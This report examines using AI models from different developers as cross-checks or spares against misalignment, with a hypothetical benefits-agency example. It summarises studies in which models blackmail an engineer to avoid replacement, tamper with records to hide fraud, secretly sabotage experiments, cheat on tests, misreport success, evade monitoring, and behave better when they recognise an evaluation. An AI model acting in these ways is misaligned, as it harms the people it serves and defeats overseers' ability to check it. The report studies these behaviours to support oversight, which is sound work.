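# Using diverse AI models to detect misalignment or to provide redundancy

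## Two uses for a second AI model

An organisation that depends on one AI model can bring in a second, built by a different developer, to protect itself against faults in the first. The second model can serve as a check, with both models doing the same work and somebody investigating when their answers differ. It can also serve as a spare that takes over if the organisation has to stop using the first. Engineers have arranged computers in both ways since the 1950s and later did the same with software. With AI models, the fault to guard against is often misalignment, which is harder to notice than a broken component because a misaligned model may keep producing plausible answers.

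### Models, misalignment and independence

An AI model is a computer program, usually produced by training on data, that takes inputs and generates outputs such as predictions, decisions or text. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has much the same definition. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface. The distinction matters when choosing a second model, because two products can have different names, interfaces and sellers but run the same model.

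The Singapore Consensus glossary defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, with the current emphasis on behaviour. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims or follows tendencies that its developers and users did not intend and would reject.

Suppose a public agency uses a model, Model A, to approve or refuse 10,000 applications for financial support each day. Under the agency's rules, an application can't be refused over a missing document if the agency already has a copy. But the developer rewarded Model A during training for closing cases quickly, and the model developed a tendency to refuse any incomplete application. Neither the developer nor the agency wanted this or would accept it if they knew. The tendency counts as misalignment even though it involves no hostile plan.

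The agency may well have tested Model A before relying on it, but tests give less assurance than they used to. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Some faults will therefore remain when the real applications start to arrive.

Model B comes from another developer. The agency hopes that the two models are independent, meaning that their faults have separate causes, so a fault in one does not make the same fault in the other more likely. Independence is a matter of degree, and having different developers is weak evidence of it. Both developers may have trained on much of the same text, or both models may derive from the same earlier model. A fault that several models have because of a common cause is called a shared fault. If B's developer also rewarded closing cases quickly,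 B may refuse the same files as A, and a comparison will show that the models agree even though both are wrong.

Model B can be used for detection or redundancy. Detection means using differences between models to find out that at least one of them is at fault. Redundancy means having another model that can take over a function when the first fails or its operator withdraws it. Engineers often use "redundancy" more broadly, for any extra unit, including one that only votes. This report uses the narrower sense to distinguish checking a model from replacing it.

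### Two units, three units and a spare

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between failures, errors and faults. A failure is the event in which a service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. At the agency, the failure is a wrongful refusal that reaches an applicant, the error is the wrong assessment of the file that led to it, and the fault is the tendency that training left in Model A. The fault stays dormant as long as every file is complete, so a week of complete files would not reveal it to the agency.

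In the same vocabulary, fault tolerance means avoiding failures despite faults. Engineers achieve it by detecting errors and then recovering from them, and a second model can help with either step.

For some faults, an exact copy is enough. Engineers can guard against worn-out parts by running identical machines side by side, on the assumption that hardware components fail independently. This does not work for software faults, because copying a program also copies its dormant faults, as Avizienis (1990) pointed out in *Software Fault Tolerance*. A second copy of Model A in another data centre would keep the agency running through a power cut, but it would refuse the same files as the first.

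When two different units do the same work, a disagreement between them shows that something is wrong, but not which unit is wrong. An old saying therefore advised sailors to take one chronometer to sea or three, never two. Two chronometers are still useful if one of them stops, because anyone can see that it has stopped and use the other. But if both run and show different times, the sailor can't tell which is right.

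Suppose Models A and B disagree one day on 300 of the 10,000 files. Each decision is a yes or a no, so if the rules allow only one right answer per file, exactly one model is wrong on each of the 300. All 300 mistakes could be A's, all could be B's, or they could be any mix. The count also leaves out files on which both models are wrong, because those are among the 9,700 on which they agree.

According to Avizienis, a pair of programs that disagree can either shut down safely or start a supplementary recovery process. The agency can do a little of each by holding back the decision on a disputed file and having a caseworker read it. The caseworker's reading is an example of adjudication, the procedure that decides which side of a disagreement is right.

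Three units make a majority vote possible. *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (Lyons and Vanderkulk, 1962) takes up an idea from the mathematician John von Neumann, in which three identical modules feed a voting circuit that passes on whatever at least two of them output, so one faulty module does no harm. The paper's calculation assumes that the modules fail independently, and it shows no gain when a single module is more likely to fail than to work. The modules' outputs are also binary, which guarantees a majority among three. But three AI models that each propose a sum of money could return three different figures, with no majority.

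Koenig and Holt (1979), in *Recovery from Soft Errors in Triplicated Computer Systems Operating in Lock-Step*, built a trio of this kind from commercial microcomputers running identical programs off one clock. Once per clock cycle, a comparator checked a data line from each machine. If one line differed from the other two, the comparator disconnected it and recorded which machine had failed, and the system then restored that machine's memory from a working neighbour. But if the faulty machine has to stay disconnected, only two remain, and no majority can settle their next disagreement. The agency would face the same situation if it added a Model C, saw B and C outvote A, and withdrew A.

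A spare can take over even if no one has compared outputs. In what Koenig and Holt call spare switching, a passive unit waits until an active one fails. The NASA Office of Logic Design gives the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's self-test-and-repair computer as an example. Its spares stayed unpowered until they had to replace a unit with a permanent fault. The disadvantage of an idle spare is that it must reconstruct the current state of the work after the active computer fails. At the agency, that state would include half-finished applications and letters awaiting a reply.

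The spare also depends on some signal that the first unit has failed. In a software design called the recovery block, this signal comes from an acceptance test. Avizienis traces the design to research that Brian Randell started at the University of Newcastle upon Tyne in 1970. The computer runs one version of a program and applies the test to the result. If the result fails, the computer restores its earlier state and runs the next version. If the test misses an error, the error reaches the user and the alternative version never runs.

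### Versions that differ on purpose

The idea of making the units different is older than electronic computers. In 1834 Dionysius Lardner, writing about Charles Babbage's calculating engine, recommended giving the same computation to "separate and independent computers", meaning people who did calculations, and thought the check would be even better if they used different methods. Avizienis, who quotes the passage, began work on a software equivalent at the University of California, Los Angeles in 1975. Liming Chen and Avizienis published it in 1977 as N-version programming, where N is the number of versions.

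1. A coordinating team writes a common specification. It states what the program must do and leaves out, as far as possible, how to do it. Gaps and ambiguities in this document are dangerous because they can lead teams that have never met into the same mistake.
2. Separate teams each write a version. They may not talk to one another, and they put their questions to the coordinators in writing, so that the coordinators can later trace any "fault leak" between teams. The specification may also require different programming languages, algorithms or tools.
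3. The specification fixes comparison points, the places at which every version must hand over its results.
4. A decision rule looks for a consensus among the results. The coordinators settle beforehand how much numerical difference to tolerate and what should happen if there is no consensus.

By 1990, Avizienis could cite the method's use in systems where failures have serious consequences, such as railway switching and the flight control computers of the Boeing 737-300 and the Airbus A-310. The method assumes that independent work greatly reduces the chance of identical faults, which Chen and Avizienis themselves called a conjecture. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested that conjecture again in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using AI agents as the programmers. The versions failed together more often than chance would predict, but majority votes among three versions still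 reduced failures.

An agency that buys two finished models can follow only part of this recipe. It can write the common specification, which would consist of the eligibility rules and the form in which each model must return a decision. It can also put the comparison point between the decision and the letter to the applicant, and choose the decision rule. It cannot require separate development, as Chen and Avizienis could by forbidding their teams to talk, because both developers have already done their work. The agency may also have no way to learn what data or methods they had in common.

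Avizienis also considered a problem closer to misalignment than ordinary bugs are, which is harmful code deliberately inserted into a program. He argued that separate versions of the program would make a single piece of such code detectable, because a saboteur would find it difficult to insert identical copies into a majority of them. This suggests that using different AI models could help detect tampering with one of them. It would help less with tendencies that arise in training, since two developers using similar data and rewards could produce the same tendency without any sabotage.

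### Model B at the agency

To check Model A's work, the agency gives Model B the same 10,000 files but not A's decisions. A simple program compares each pair of decisions before any letter goes out. Matching decisions stand, and a caseworker decides the remaining cases. After some weeks, the caseworkers may notice that many of the disputed files lack a document and that A refused nearly all of these. Any single refusal could have been a slip, but the pattern suggests a tendency and gives the agency specific evidence to take to A's developer.

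For this purpose, Model B does not have to be good enough to run the service. A cheaper model that makes more mistakes could still reveal the pattern, though the caseworkers would have more disputes to read.

If Model B is a spare, it might not read any live files before it replaces Model A. The agency keeps a contract with B's developer, a working connection to the agency's files, and a set of instructions it has tested on old cases. When an auditor discovers the wrongful refusals or A's developer announces the fault, the agency moves the work to B, a step called the switchover. The agency doesn't need to have run the two models side by side beforehand.

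B also does not have to match A on every task. If B handles applications from single people well and joint applications badly, the agency can send it the single ones and leave the joint ones to staff. Avizienis and colleagues describe such a system as being in a degraded mode, in which it still offers some of the services that users need. The agency requires only partial substitutability, meaning that B can do enough of A's work for the function to continue.

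The two uses have different requirements, so a model can be good in one role and useless in the other. Model B might expose A's tendency within a month but be far too slow to decide 10,000 applications a day. Or it might take over the whole service smoothly but refuse incomplete files just as A did, so applicants would gain nothing from the switch.

| | Detection | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| What has to be true of the work | A's misalignment shows in its behaviour | Partial substitutability: B can do enough of A's work |
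| What has to be true of the faults | A and B do not share the fault | B does not have the fault that made the agency withdraw A |
| What the agency has to add | Adjudication of the disagreements | A signal to switch, from a comparison or from another source |

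## Deciding which failures the second model is meant to cover

Model B can't protect the agency against every way Model A might fail. Before the agency chooses whether to use Model B as a check or a spare, it has to decide which of four failures it wants Model B to cover.

| Failure | Does comparing A with B help? | Does having B as a spare help? |
|---|---|---|
| A becomes unavailable | No, because the outage is already obvious | Yes |
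| The agency knows that A is misaligned | Only to test B for the same fault | Yes, if B lacks the fault |
| A is misaligned and nobody knows | Yes, if the fault shows in A's decisions and B lacks it | Only after somebody finds the fault |
| A and B have the same misalignment | No | No |

When A becomes unavailable, the agency notices without comparing models, because decisions stop arriving. Which backup it needs still depends on the cause. A second copy of A in another data centre covers a power cut, but not a decision by A's developer to withdraw the model, because that would remove both copies. Model B covers both cases, unless the two developers rent their computers from the same company and that company has the outage.

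If an auditor has already shown that A wrongly refuses incomplete files, the agency needs somewhere else to send the work. Comparison still has a limited use, because the agency can run B on the files that A wrongly refused and see whether B refuses them too.

Silent misalignment calls for using the second model for both detection and redundancy. A spare model B would stay unused while model A kept wrongly refusing people, because the letters go out on time and most of the decisions are right. If B reads the same files, its disagreements with A may expose A's tendency, but only if the misalignment affects A's decisions, which not every kind does.

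Neither use works if the models share a fault, and adding a Model C with the same fault would only make their agreement look more convincing. The agency needs evidence from outside the models, such as appeals from refused applicants or a caseworker's review of files on which the models agreed. If 2% of the agreed decisions are wrong, a random sample of 200 would contain about four of them, with a less than 2% chance of containing none. But if the caseworkers find a shared fault, the agency still has no sound model to switch to.

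### How the two uses depend on each other

Suppose A wrongly refuses 200 applicants a day. The agency takes 30 days to find the fault and another ten to move the work to B, so 8,000 people are wrongly refused. A spare that could start immediately would cut this to 6,000. Finding the fault after five days, with the same ten-day switchover, would cut it to 3,000. If nobody finds the fault, the spare prevents none of the refusals, however well prepared it is.

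If the agency can detect the fault but has no replacement for A, it still needs a way to decide applications. On day 30 it knows that A is faulty, but 10,000 applications still arrive every day. If a caseworker can decide 40 a day, the agency would need 250 caseworkers to do without A. Otherwise it must either keep using A or stop deciding applications, which would also hurt people who need the money.

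Knowing that A's fault concerns files with a missing document still helps, because the agency can send those files to staff and leave the rest to A. This works for a narrow fault that people understand. It would work poorly for a model that pursued its own aim, because nobody could list in advance the files where that aim would matter.

### The arithmetic of adding models

Suppose, for illustration, that each model has a 5% chance of being misaligned, independently of the others. With *n* models and a chance *p* for each, the chance that at least one is misaligned is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance that all of them are is *p*ⁿ.

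| Number of models | At least one misaligned | All misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.75% | 1 in 400 |
| 3 | 14% | 1 in 8,000 |
| 5 | 23% | about 3 in 10 million |

An agency that buys more models is therefore more likely to own a misaligned one, and much less likely to own nothing else. The figure of 3 in 10 million sounds reassuring, but it describes the agency's risk only if a single aligned model is enough to prevent the harm. Whether it is enough depends on how the agency arranges the work:

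- If A decides every file and four spares stand idle, applicants face a 5% chance of dealing with a misaligned model, however many spares there are.
- If the agency divides the files equally among five models, there is a 23% chance that some applicants get a misaligned one. Each individual applicant's chance is still 5%.
- If all five models read every file and a majority decides, three of them must have the same fault to cause a wrongful refusal. The chance that at least three of five are misaligned is about 1 in 860.
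- If a refusal goes out only when all five models refuse, one model without the fault is enough to stop it, and 3 in 10 million is the right figure.

The last rule protects against one kind of misalignment but can leave the agency more exposed to the opposite kind, because it also lets any one model force an approval. If each model had an independent 5% chance of tending to approve ineligible applications, the agency would have a 23% chance of paying out money because of that tendency.

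The aligned model also has to make a difference while the harm can still be prevented or undone. The agency can reverse a wrongful refusal after a few weeks, though the applicant may have gone without money in the meantime, but a missile strike has to be stopped before it happens.

A shared cause makes it much more likely that all five models are misaligned together. If each model's overall chance of misalignment stays at 5%, but 1 percentage point of it comes from flawed training data that all five developers used, the chance that all five are misaligned is about 1%. That is some 32,000 times what it would be if their failures were independent. The chance that at least one is misaligned falls slightly, to 19%. Adding more models would barely reduce the 1%. If the whole 5% came from the shared cause, both chances would be 5%, and five models would be no safer than one.

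Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a shared cause would make the all-misaligned case about 320 times as likely as it would be if each model's misalignment were independent. The probability calculated by assuming independence is therefore nearly useless to a designer who has no estimate of how likely a shared cause is. Tests can measure how often models err on the same cases, but that is only indirect evidence about whether they share a misalignment.

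### Several suppliers as protection against a coup

The best-developed argument for buying from several suppliers is in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought on how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. One of the main risks it describes is secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve the institution that runs it but actually works for someone else. The head of an AI company might order such a loyalty deliberately, but it is still misalignment for the government that buys the system, because the government would reject it.

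Forethought asks governments to buy AI for critical systems from multiple independent providers, partly to help with detection. If several AI projects have similar capabilities, their systems can monitor each other in high-stakes settings. If one project is far ahead, outsiders might lack the expertise to check its systems, and its own AI would be an unreliable auditor because it might be disloyal too. The monitors therefore need to be independent of the leading project and close to it in capability.

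Another part is closer to redundancy. Forethought calls a sole project a "single point of failure", because a secret loyalty or a security hole in its systems would affect everything the government runs. If the government withdrew the first supplier's systems, it could keep using a second supplier's. It would also need a way to make that withdrawal, and Forethought suggests a human-controlled off-switch for autonomous weapons that does not depend on the AI's own behaviour.

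In an appendix, Forethought proposes that militaries divide their autonomous systems among providers so that no single provider could stage a coup by subverting its share. This purpose is distinct from detection and redundancy. Dividing the systems limits what one faulty supplier controls, so it could help even if nobody had discovered the systems' hidden loyalty. It is harder to say how much it would help. Forethought observes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when these could keep other forces from intervening. A fifth of an automated army might be enough if the rest did not respond, and the rest could respond only if somebody noticed in time.

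If each supplier has an independent 5% chance of being subverted, a government that moves from one supplier to five raises its chance of having some disloyal systems from 5% to 23%. The move is worthwhile only if a partly subverted army is much less dangerous than a wholly subverted one.

Forethought does take shared causes of failure seriously. If all the suppliers used AI from one project to design their weapons, that project could subvert every weapon, so Forethought recommends that different suppliers use different AI projects. It also warns that AI systems working in a rush may reuse the same software across many designs, so a few vulnerabilities would compromise most of them. A government following this advice would have to find out which models helped build each product as well as which company sold it. However, Forethought bases its case on reasoning and illustrative scenarios, and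 does not test whether one project's systems would notice hidden loyalties in another's.

### Diversity because perfect alignment is impossible

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* that nobody can guarantee the alignment of a sufficiently general AI system, and that society should therefore encourage competing systems with different goals. If one system becomes harmful, "others can counterbalance it", according to King's College London's press notice, *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026).

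*Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI* proves that no procedure can tell, for every possible AI agent, whether the agent's answers will settle down. The proof uses an agent that runs some program internally and gives stable answers only if that program stops. A procedure that worked for every agent could therefore also tell whether any program will eventually stop, which Alan Turing showed is impossible.

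This rules out a universal test, but it doesn't show that any particular model is misaligned, or that the agency can't check Model A for a tendency to refuse incomplete files. It also weakens the case for the proposed remedy. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues write that steering an AI's behaviour is impossible "for exactly the same reason". If they are right, there is no guarantee that other agents could steer a harmful one back.

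The researchers argue for diversity separately, in a few lines of the supplement. They say the probability that all agents adopt harmful behaviour falls exponentially as the number of agents grows, "assuming orthogonal objectives", meaning goals unrelated to one another. The figure of 3 in 10 million comes from this reasoning, which requires the agents to fail independently. The researchers assume that independence, but unrelated goals would not ensure it. One model built to maximise profit and another built to protect forests could still have the same fault if they learned from the same text.

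*Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, a 2025 preprint, set out to test the claim on current models. The researchers ran a set of ten debates on ethical topics such as euthanasia and the exploitation of the Earth, once with commercial models and once with open models, which anyone can download. The models took turns commenting, up to a limit of 50 comments or 45 minutes per debate. A human expert provoked the commercial models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two of the open models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, had instructions to provoke the others.

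Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues analysed 1,029 comments with an index that combined changes in meaning, emotional tone and complexity, and they counted a sharp enough drop in the index as a change of opinion. They found few such changes among the commercial models and many among the open ones, whose comments also spread over more than 12 clusters of meaning. They interpret this variety as resilience, but concede that it "risks misalignment if it is not controlled".

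None of this measures how the chance of universal misalignment changes with the number of models. The researchers also didn't test whether comparing models would expose a misaligned one, or whether another model could take over its work. They left the counterbalancing described in the press notice largely untested too, because the influence scores cover only the models that the provocateurs were trying to move and don't measure whether those models ever persuaded a provocateur.

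The results may even count against the exponential claim. If a subversive model can persuade others to join it, a fault in one model makes a similar fault in another more likely, so the faults are not independent. This gives the agency a good reason to keep withholding A's decisions from B.

### The case for fewer models

People who prefer fewer, better-governed AI projects focus on the 23%. They see each new project as another chance of producing a misaligned system. If a single misaligned system could do irreversible harm, they think society should run as few projects as possible and inspect each one carefully. Having an aligned system as well may not help much if attack is easier than defence, as they expect it to be with engineered pandemics.

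More projects could also make each one more likely to produce a misaligned model, because competitors may neglect safety to move faster. Forethought accepts that a single project could reduce racing, allow more investment in safety and make models harder to steal. If racing raised each project's chance of misalignment from 5% to 8%, the chance of at least one misaligned model among five would rise to 34%. A single careful project might reduce its chance to 2%. The risk of theft also grows with the number of projects. If thieves have a 15% chance of stealing from each of three projects, and these chances are independent, they have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

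Those who favour having several projects reply that one responsible developer might rescue the rest, either by finding a reliable way to align models and sharing it, or by producing such strong evidence of danger that every other developer changes course. Having more projects also makes it more likely that at least one succeeds. If each has an independent 40% chance of producing an aligned system, the chance that all of them fail falls from 60% with one project to about 8% with five. The sceptics answer that developers have commercial reasons to keep a successful method secret, and that the evidence of danger may be too ambiguous to persuade their rivals.

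The disagreement is about whether aligned systems could stop a misaligned one before it did irreversible harm. The answer may change as AI becomes more capable. Someone who thinks one good project can rescue the others today might expect one bad project to cause a catastrophe despite the good ones once AI can design weapons that could end civilisation.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares having a single Western project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do any intellectual task a human can, with having several. Forethought concludes that it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, but tentatively guesses that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. It recommends improving whichever arrangement comes about rather than pushing for a single project. A regulator could improve governance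 without reducing the number of developers by imposing the same safety rules on all of them.

The agency has a smaller choice to make because models A and B already exist. Buying B doesn't create another model that might be misaligned, but it gives a second model access to applicants' files. If B can only send its decisions to the comparison program, a misaligned B could waste the caseworkers' time or hide a fault by agreeing with A, but it couldn't refuse anyone by itself. If B can also send letters and make payments, two models could harm applicants directly, and the chance that at least one of them is misaligned rises from 5% to 9.75%.

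## Checking whether the misalignment would show in behaviour

The agency's comparison program receives only the two models' outputs. If Models A and B both refuse an application, the program records a match, whether A was applying the eligibility rules or just clearing its queue. A comparison will expose A's misalignment only if the misalignment makes A do something that B does not, and only if the program receives the part of the output where they differ. The agency's program compares only decisions, so it would miss a letter in which A gave the applicant the wrong deadline for an appeal. Comparing output probabilities instead of finished texts can pick up finer differences, but the misalignment must still produce a difference in what the program compares.

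### Five kinds of misalignment

| Kind of misalignment | Example at the agency | What a comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, visible misconduct | A refuses every file with a missing document | Many similar disagreements within days |
| Misconduct with a rare trigger | A wrongly refuses only files with one unusual combination of benefits | Nothing until such a file arrives, then one disagreement |
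| Harm hidden in output that looks normal | A's decision is right, but its letter leaves out the right to appeal | Nothing, unless the comparison covers letters |
| A slight, persistent bias | A is a little too strict on borderline files | A lopsided pattern over many files, with no single decision clearly wrong |
| Conduct common to all the models | A and B both refuse incomplete files | Agreement |

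Frequent misconduct is the easy case, because caseworkers who read the disputes will keep meeting the same mistake.

A rare trigger is much harder to find. Suppose it occurs in one file in 100,000, or about once every ten days at the agency. Over those ten days the models also disagree on about 3,000 other files, so a caseworker would probably correct the wrongful refusal but assume it was an ordinary mistake. The comparison would protect that applicant without revealing the tendency. A trial before launch would probably miss the trigger too. If the agency compared the models on 20,000 old files, there would be an 82% chance that none contained it.

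Harm can also occur in a part of the work that nobody compares. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) wrote code for people. In around 2% of sessions an agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in around another 2% an agent seriously evaded monitoring. One agent that had to convert a set of software tests to a new format deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete. An honest agent that had converted every test would have written much the same report, so the missing test would have shown up only if someone had compared the code.

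A slight bias shows up only in totals over many files. Suppose the models disagree on 300 files a day, and A is the stricter one on 160 of them. If each model were equally likely to be the stricter one on any disputed file, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one day in four. After ten days at the same rate, the split would be 1,600 to 1,400, and chance would produce one at least that uneven less than once in 1,000 times. The agency would then know that the models apply different standards, but not whether A is too strict or B too lenient, because a reasonable caseworker could have decided each of those files either way.

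Another way to expose this kind of bias is to keep the case fixed and change one detail that shouldn't matter. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) did this with models acting as judges in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. Each judge read a transcript in which another model had refused its operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and had to label whether that model had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 calls when told that a "non-compliant" label would help train future models out of such refusals, and in 3.3% when told that a "compliant" label would do so.

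Lynch and colleagues concede that one wrong verdict in a related experiment was "perhaps defensible" on its own. Only the difference between the two conditions shows that the stated consequence changed the labels. The agency could use the same method by giving A a file twice and changing, say, the home district the second time. This test doesn't need a Model B, because it compares A with itself.

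### How much models differ in visible misconduct

For frequent, visible misconduct, the agency needs a Model B that behaves differently from A. There is good evidence that such models exist. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to satisfy a check or a stated goal without doing the task properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

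Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
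| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates, but a developer's name is only a rough guide. Google DeepMind's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so an agency that chose B for its good record would have to check each new version that replaced it. The estimates are also imprecise. Faisal's range for Claude Opus 5.5, 1.2% to 7.8%, separates it from Grok 4.7 but leaves its rank among the better models uncertain.

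A difference in cheating rates is evidence about which model is at fault in a single case, but it is often weak evidence. Suppose exactly one of two models cheated on a task and nobody knows which. If they cheat independently at rates of 62.8% and 0.8%, the odds are about 200 to 1 that the model with the higher rate did it. With rates of 8.0% and 4.1%, the odds are only about 2 to 1, so an agency that always blamed the model with the higher rate would be wrong about a third of the time.

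Those odds also hold only if the models cheat as often on the agency's work as they did on Gray Swan's, and they may not. In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions of them. And the odds apply only when somebody already knows that one model cheated, whereas most disagreements at the agency will come from ordinary mistakes or judgement calls.

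The agency also can't learn from an average rate whether two models cheat on the same occasions. Two models that each cheat in 10% of runs might do so in the same runs, in which case comparing them would reveal nothing, or always in different runs, in which case every instance would produce a difference. Gray Swan publishes its results for each environment as well as overall, so a designer can at least see whether two candidates do badly in the same environments.

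### Models that misbehave alike

Some misconduct is common to nearly every model that researchers test. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks. All but one cheated under ordinary instructions, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. An explicit ban with a list of forbidden actions and a warning of automatic failure reduced the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating.

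The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found cheating in all five leading models that it put through cybersecurity tests. When the institute later asked the models about what they had done, the models said it was wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. This suggests that one model may not object to another's shortcuts. The institute treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor that looked for cheating could have missed some. But these results don't show that the models cheat in the same cases, and comparing models could still catch one that cheated alone.

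Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" study of June 2025 tested 16 models from developers including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI in the same situation. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes the best-known scenario. A model working for a fictional company reads emails showing that it is about to be replaced and that the engineer behind the decision is having an affair. It can accept the replacement or threaten to reveal the affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the engineer in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

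Rates this high would make a comparison between models falsely reassuring. If two models each blackmail in 80% of runs, independently, both do it in 64% of runs and exactly one does it in 32%. A program that flagged only differences would flag about a third of the runs, although 96% of them contained blackmail. A person could recognise a blackmail email without a second model. The problem is more serious for less obvious misconduct, which the agency would be relying on the comparison to detect.

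Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that the scenarios were artificial. They wrote that they had "deliberately constructed scenarios with limited options" and forced the models to choose between failure and harm. They called another scenario, in which a model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert, "extremely contrived". The rates therefore don't estimate how often a model would blackmail anyone in a real job.

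Anthropic's researchers took the similarity across developers as a sign of a more fundamental risk. The experiment's design weakens that conclusion too, because models with only two options will look more alike than they would with twenty. Still, models from five developers mostly chose blackmail when they could have refused.

Anthropic says every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 gets full marks on that test, according to heise's *Anthropic finds answer* (2026). Lynch and colleagues then looked for new failures in 2026 models from six developers, running each model 20 times per scenario. In one scenario, a company founder wants help hiding from investors a $35,000 payment to himself. The researchers counted the runs in which a model altered or created company records that could hide the evidence.

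| Model | Runs with record tampering, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 |

If these rates held in real work, DeepSeek V4 and Grok 4.3 would be nearly useless as checks on each other for this kind of fraud, even though their developers are in different countries. DeepSeek V4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would differ almost every time.

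The same pair might do badly on another fault, so the agency can't rely on one partner for A in every case. In a scenario about AI research, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with an experiment it objected to in 11 of 20 runs, and in one of these it reported the experiment as a success. Kimi K2.6 acted secretly once, and the other ten models never did. Yet all 12 models interfered without permission in some runs, though they usually told the team. Comparing the models would have made Gemini's secrecy stand out, but overriding the team's decision would have looked normal.

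Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results. They searched for scenarios that would make particular models fail, so a low rate for another model may only mean that nobody found a version of the scenario that would make it fail. A model that never misbehaved in 20 runs could also still have a true misbehaviour rate of up to 16%, by the 95% interval that the researchers use.

Models can also become more alike after deployment if they read each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Most copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. If the agency showed B examples of A's wrongful refusals, B could therefore start making them too, even if the examples were marked as mistakes.

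### Models that recognise tests

Before launch, the agency will want to run A and B on old files and compare the results. Agreement here is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model may recognise the trial and behave differently from how it would after launch.

In 12 of its 20 runs of the research scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but the difference is too small to mean much. A model can also recognise that it is being tested without writing so. Lynch and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being evaluated, and its blackmail rate on the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. At least part of its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on recognising the test.

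Training a model on cases similar to those in a test can also make the test less informative. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training models on ethical dilemmas similar to those in the blackmail test. The measured rate of misalignment fell, but checks using situations unlike those in the training showed no such improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained this way. Sonnet 4.5 scored near zero for blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

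A perfect score can therefore come from a real improvement or from familiarity with the test. Kutasov and colleagues did improve results on both the original test and the broader checks by training the model on conversations in which it advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. As a customer, the agency would have trouble telling which kind of training had produced its own model's score.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) goes further and argues that no test before deployment can catch what it calls an agentic insider threat, a model that behaves correctly in every evaluation and diverges only in real use. This is true by definition, since a model that failed an evaluation would not fit the description. The argument does not establish how many such models exist, and it does not rule out detecting them by comparing models after launch, since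 their behaviour does eventually diverge.

If both models behave well only when they recognise a test, they will agree on the old files and the agency will learn almost nothing about their live behaviour. The trial can still show whether B can do the work, but to detect this kind of misalignment, the agency has to keep comparing the models on live files. It can also compare the rates of disagreement on old and live files. If A and B disagreed on 1% of old files and disagree on 3% of live ones, either the new files are harder or at least one model is behaving differently. To find out which, the agency could have caseworkers decide a sample of both sets without seeing the models' answers.

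### Hidden loyalties

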